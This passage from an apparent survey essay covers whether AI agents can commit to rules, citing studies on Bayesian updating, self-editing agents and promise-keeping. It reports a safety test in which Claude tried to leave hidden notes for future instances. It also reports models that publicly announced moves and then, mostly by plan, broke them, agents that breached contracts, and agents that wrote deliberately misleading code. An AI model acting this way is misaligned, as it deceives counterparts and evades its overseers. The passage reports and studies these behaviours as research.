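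- **Response to context.** The context is all the text the model is given at one time. New information in the context changes the model's output without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- **Memory and instructions.** The agent may save notes or edit standing instructions, which the program then adds to later contexts.
- **Training.** The developer changes the weights, which can alter the model's response to any context.

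| Process | Who controls it | Could the agent bind it? | Could another party check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to context | The developer, through the weights, and anyone who supplies text | No, because later output can contradict an earlier promise | Partly, by testing the same model on the same full context |
| Memory and instructions | The operator, and the agent if the operator lets it write | Only if it cannot later edit the note and reliably follows it | Yes, if the operator reveals the files and can show that the agent uses them |
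| Training | The developer, or a firm that trains the model further | No, unless someone gives it control of its own training | Hardly, because nobody can read a rule off the weights |

As long as its weights stay the same, a language model gives each output the same probability in a given context. It therefore has a fixed policy in roughly the sense that a learning algorithm does, but the developer chose that policy and can replace it.

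Memory is what the agent can influence most. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that an agent might gain a strategic advantage by not storing new data, or might leave messages for its future selves. The paper cites a safety test in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later instances. Not storing data could have the same effect as the clerk keeping the prosecutor's full report from the judge, but only if others knew that the agent had no other copy.

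### How closely do models follow Bayes' rule?

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain tested Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, in two-player poker. They asked the model for its beliefs during play and compared 1,084 answers with two Bayesian benchmarks, one based only on the cards and the other on both the cards and the opponent's actions.

The model's beliefs were closer to the benchmark that ignored the opponent's actions, but only by 0.014 on a distance measure that runs from 0 to at most 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017). Other errors were much larger. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent, when the correct figure was 66 per cent. Its changes of belief were three to six times too big and correlated with the correct changes at only about 0.06. An opponent who assumed that this model conditionalized would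 predict its beliefs badly.

Newer studies find better but still uneven updating. *BayesBench* (2026) tracks models' beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns. Larger models were better at working out hidden facts, such as a coin's bias, but they sometimes overreacted and made overly extreme predictions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs a model states with beliefs measured from its internal workings. In early rounds, the internal beliefs changed in a much more Bayesian way than the stated ones, but updating got worse as the interaction went on. A model's stated beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to how it updates.

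Models can also misjudge their opponents. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The model misjudged its opponent in almost half of the rounds. When it judged correctly, it learned to cooperate. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) argues that correctly predicting an opponent's next move does not show that a model is tracking how the opponent changes. It therefore uses opponents with known updating rules and scores the model's forecasts separately from its winnings.

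Even a model that conditionalized perfectly in all these tests would not be committed to doing so. Its developer could later retrain it, and it might respond differently in untested contexts.

### Telling a model which rule to use

A developer or operator could try to choose the rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models formulas for updating, including Grether's rule and a pull towards a fixed belief. The models played the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They received the evidence in three rounds, in an order that favoured either the prosecution or the defence.

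The table gives the share of cases in which each model voted to convict after the first round, when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first.

| Model | Told to conditionalize | Told to pull towards a fixed belief | Told to overreact to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.0% | 26.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 37.3% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.5% | 6.8% | 88.0% |
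| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 97.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.9% | 47.0% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 41.0% | 73.5% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models can approximate the formulas but small ones cannot do so consistently. The instruction to move towards a fixed belief sharply reduced convictions by four of the models, but not by GPT-OSS-120B or the smallest Llama model. Conviction rates under this instruction ranged from 6.8 to 97.5 per cent, so a prosecutor who knew only the formula could not have predicted the verdicts.

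The order of the evidence also affected the models, even when Cheng and colleagues told them to conditionalize. Verdicts could reasonably differ after the first round, when the models had received different evidence. By the end, the evidence was the same in either order, so a Bayesian would have reached the same belief. A persuader who controls the order could exploit this weakness whatever the model's stated rule.

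For small models, training worked better than instructions. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three such models for giving beliefs close to those the formulas prescribed, then tested them with settings outside the training range. The models' average error fell by 26.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B still missed the prescribed belief by an average of 17.5 percentage points, an error large enough to change many verdicts.

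The experimenters chose the rule in all these tests. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) treats that choice as a game in which each player chooses a prompt to guide a model's reasoning, much as the owners in the duopoly chose managers.

### Reasoning agents in repeated games

An opponent might instead learn an agent's rule by playing against it. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that draw one possible opponent strategy at random from their posterior, then play a best response to it. Kang proves that in an infinitely repeated game, their play almost surely comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result for this procedure depends on several assumptions:

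- Each agent conditionalizes on a finite list of possible opponent strategies, and the true one is on the list.
- Every strategy on the list gives every move at least some small probability.
- The evidence keeps distinguishing the true strategy from the false ones.
- The game is not one of a class, including rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and best responses may conflict.

Drawing a strategy at random matters less as the agent becomes more certain. Suppose its posterior gives one strategy probability 0.9 and another 0.1. Two independent draws would differ with probability 1 - 0.9² - 0.1² = 0.18, and Kang proves that the agent's expected loss is at most this probability when payoffs range from 0 to 1. At 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02.

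Kang's proof assumes that each agent's prior, updating rule and decision rule stay fixed from the start. If a developer retrained an agent midway for reasons unrelated to the game, opponents would no longer be learning about the same strategy.

The theorem also guarantees accurate forecasts only for the actual course of play. An opponent who learned only from watching Alice play might never find out that she planned to dare back.

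In Kang's experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B played 200 rounds of each of five games against a copy of itself. The next table shows how often the players' moves matched an equilibrium in rounds 161 to 180, averaged over 20 matches. For the last column, Kang described a cooperative equilibrium to both copies and told each to expect the other to follow it.

| Procedure | Any listed equilibrium | The cooperative equilibrium described |
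|---|---|---|
| Choose a move directly | 0 to 64.5%, depending on the game | 0% in every game |
| Predict the next move, then respond | 100% in every game | 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, 0% in the others |
| Draw a strategy, then plan ahead | 87.8 to 100% | 92.5 to 98% |

When the players had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, the planning procedure still followed the described equilibrium 71 to 98 per cent of the time.

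The results give only limited support to Kang's conclusion that AI agents naturally reason in the way the theorem requires, because the model did much worse when it chose its moves directly. In the planning procedure, the model picks the opponent's strategy from a list of labels, and the procedure finds the best response by simulating a set of possible replies. Much of the successful rule is therefore in the procedure that Kang added. That could be an advantage for commitment, since other players could inspect the procedure more easily than the model's weights.

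### Agents that edit their own code

Some agents can already change the program around their language model. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this work to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine would rewrite its code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility. Later systems test changes instead of proving that they help.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The edits can change the agent's prompts, tools and way of working, but not the process that selects agents and maintains the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system in which the procedure that proposes edits can also be edited.

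| System | What it can change | What the designers hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt improver | The prompt | The algorithm that improves the prompt |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including prompts and tools | The process of selecting agents and keeping an archive |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure for editing it | The overall process of exploration, taken from the Darwin Gödel Machine |

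The first row follows *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which says that people write these improvement algorithms and that the algorithms do not change as the agent learns. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys other designs. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while it works on a software problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent.

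A self-modifying agent could write a fixed updating rule into its code, but a later edit could remove it. The rule would be secure only in a part of the code that the agent could not edit, and then the designers would control it. The agent may also face little pressure to adopt such a rule. If it is tested only on coding tasks, and nobody reads its code and responds to it, it has no more strategic reason to bind itself than Hibbard's ideal agent had.

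### Do models keep their word?

An agent that cannot fix its rule can still announce what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied nine leading models in six games, each played once. The models announced an action publicly and could then privately choose a different one, which they did in about 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Most of the models gave no sign in their text that they knew they were breaking a promise.

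*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded each model's private plan in repeated games before the model made its announcement and its move. When a model broke its word, it had usually planned to do so, and in the settings with the most deception this was true in more than 90 per cent of cases. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a good record in one game is weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next. Some models also treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced unequal payoffs from the first round onward.

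*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that agents broke written contracts when it suited them. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, made breaches less common but often left the agents substantially worse off. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that people often rely on an outside authority to enforce agreements, and that such an authority has to know what the parties agreed to.

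*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that fail because the agent lacks the abilities they depend on. For example, an agent might promise to remember something when nothing will store it after the conversation ends.

An agent that stores a promise may still be talked out of it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the recipient had released them. Nearly all the models revived a released promise if a bystander asked. Giving the models a rule about who may release a promise corrected whom they deferred to. An agent could also record the state of each promise in its own ledger, though this would not force it to comply.

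### Commitments in readable code

A language model can also write a short program to play a game for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84.2 per cent when nearly all names were scrambled. Models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness.

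Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents could then study the results and the opponent's code before writing new programs, and they did this ten times. An agent could not change its program while it was running, so it was bound for ten rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs similar to tit-for-tat. The programs used their opponents' code most at the start and later relied more on the history of play. Agents told to use deception sometimes wrote code meant to mislead its reader, though they did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a simulation of how these types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive agents could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins, agents told only to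 maximise their payoff displaced both.

These experiments come closest to the commitments that the models assume, but the experimenters guaranteed that each program saw the other's real code and that the submitted programs were the ones that ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that this may overstate what agents would know in other settings, and they did not formally verify any programs. Reading code with a language model, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes, avoids the need for a proof, but the model can make mistakes and the code can be misleading.

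Checking a whole agent would be much harder. Another party would have to know its weights, hidden instructions, memory and surrounding program, and be sure that all of these would still be in use when the agent had to keep its commitment. A cryptographic fingerprint could show that a file of weights had not changed, but not how the model would behave or whether the operator was running that file. If the weights were public, the other party could test a copy, but it would still need the agent's full context.

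Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents also lack the systems of identity and registration that let people and firms make enforceable contracts. As one option, they discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or organisation that is legally responsible for its actions. This could give whoever controls the agent's updating rule a reason not to change it, though it would not reveal the rule. They caution that the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and an agent with very general instructions may take many such actions.
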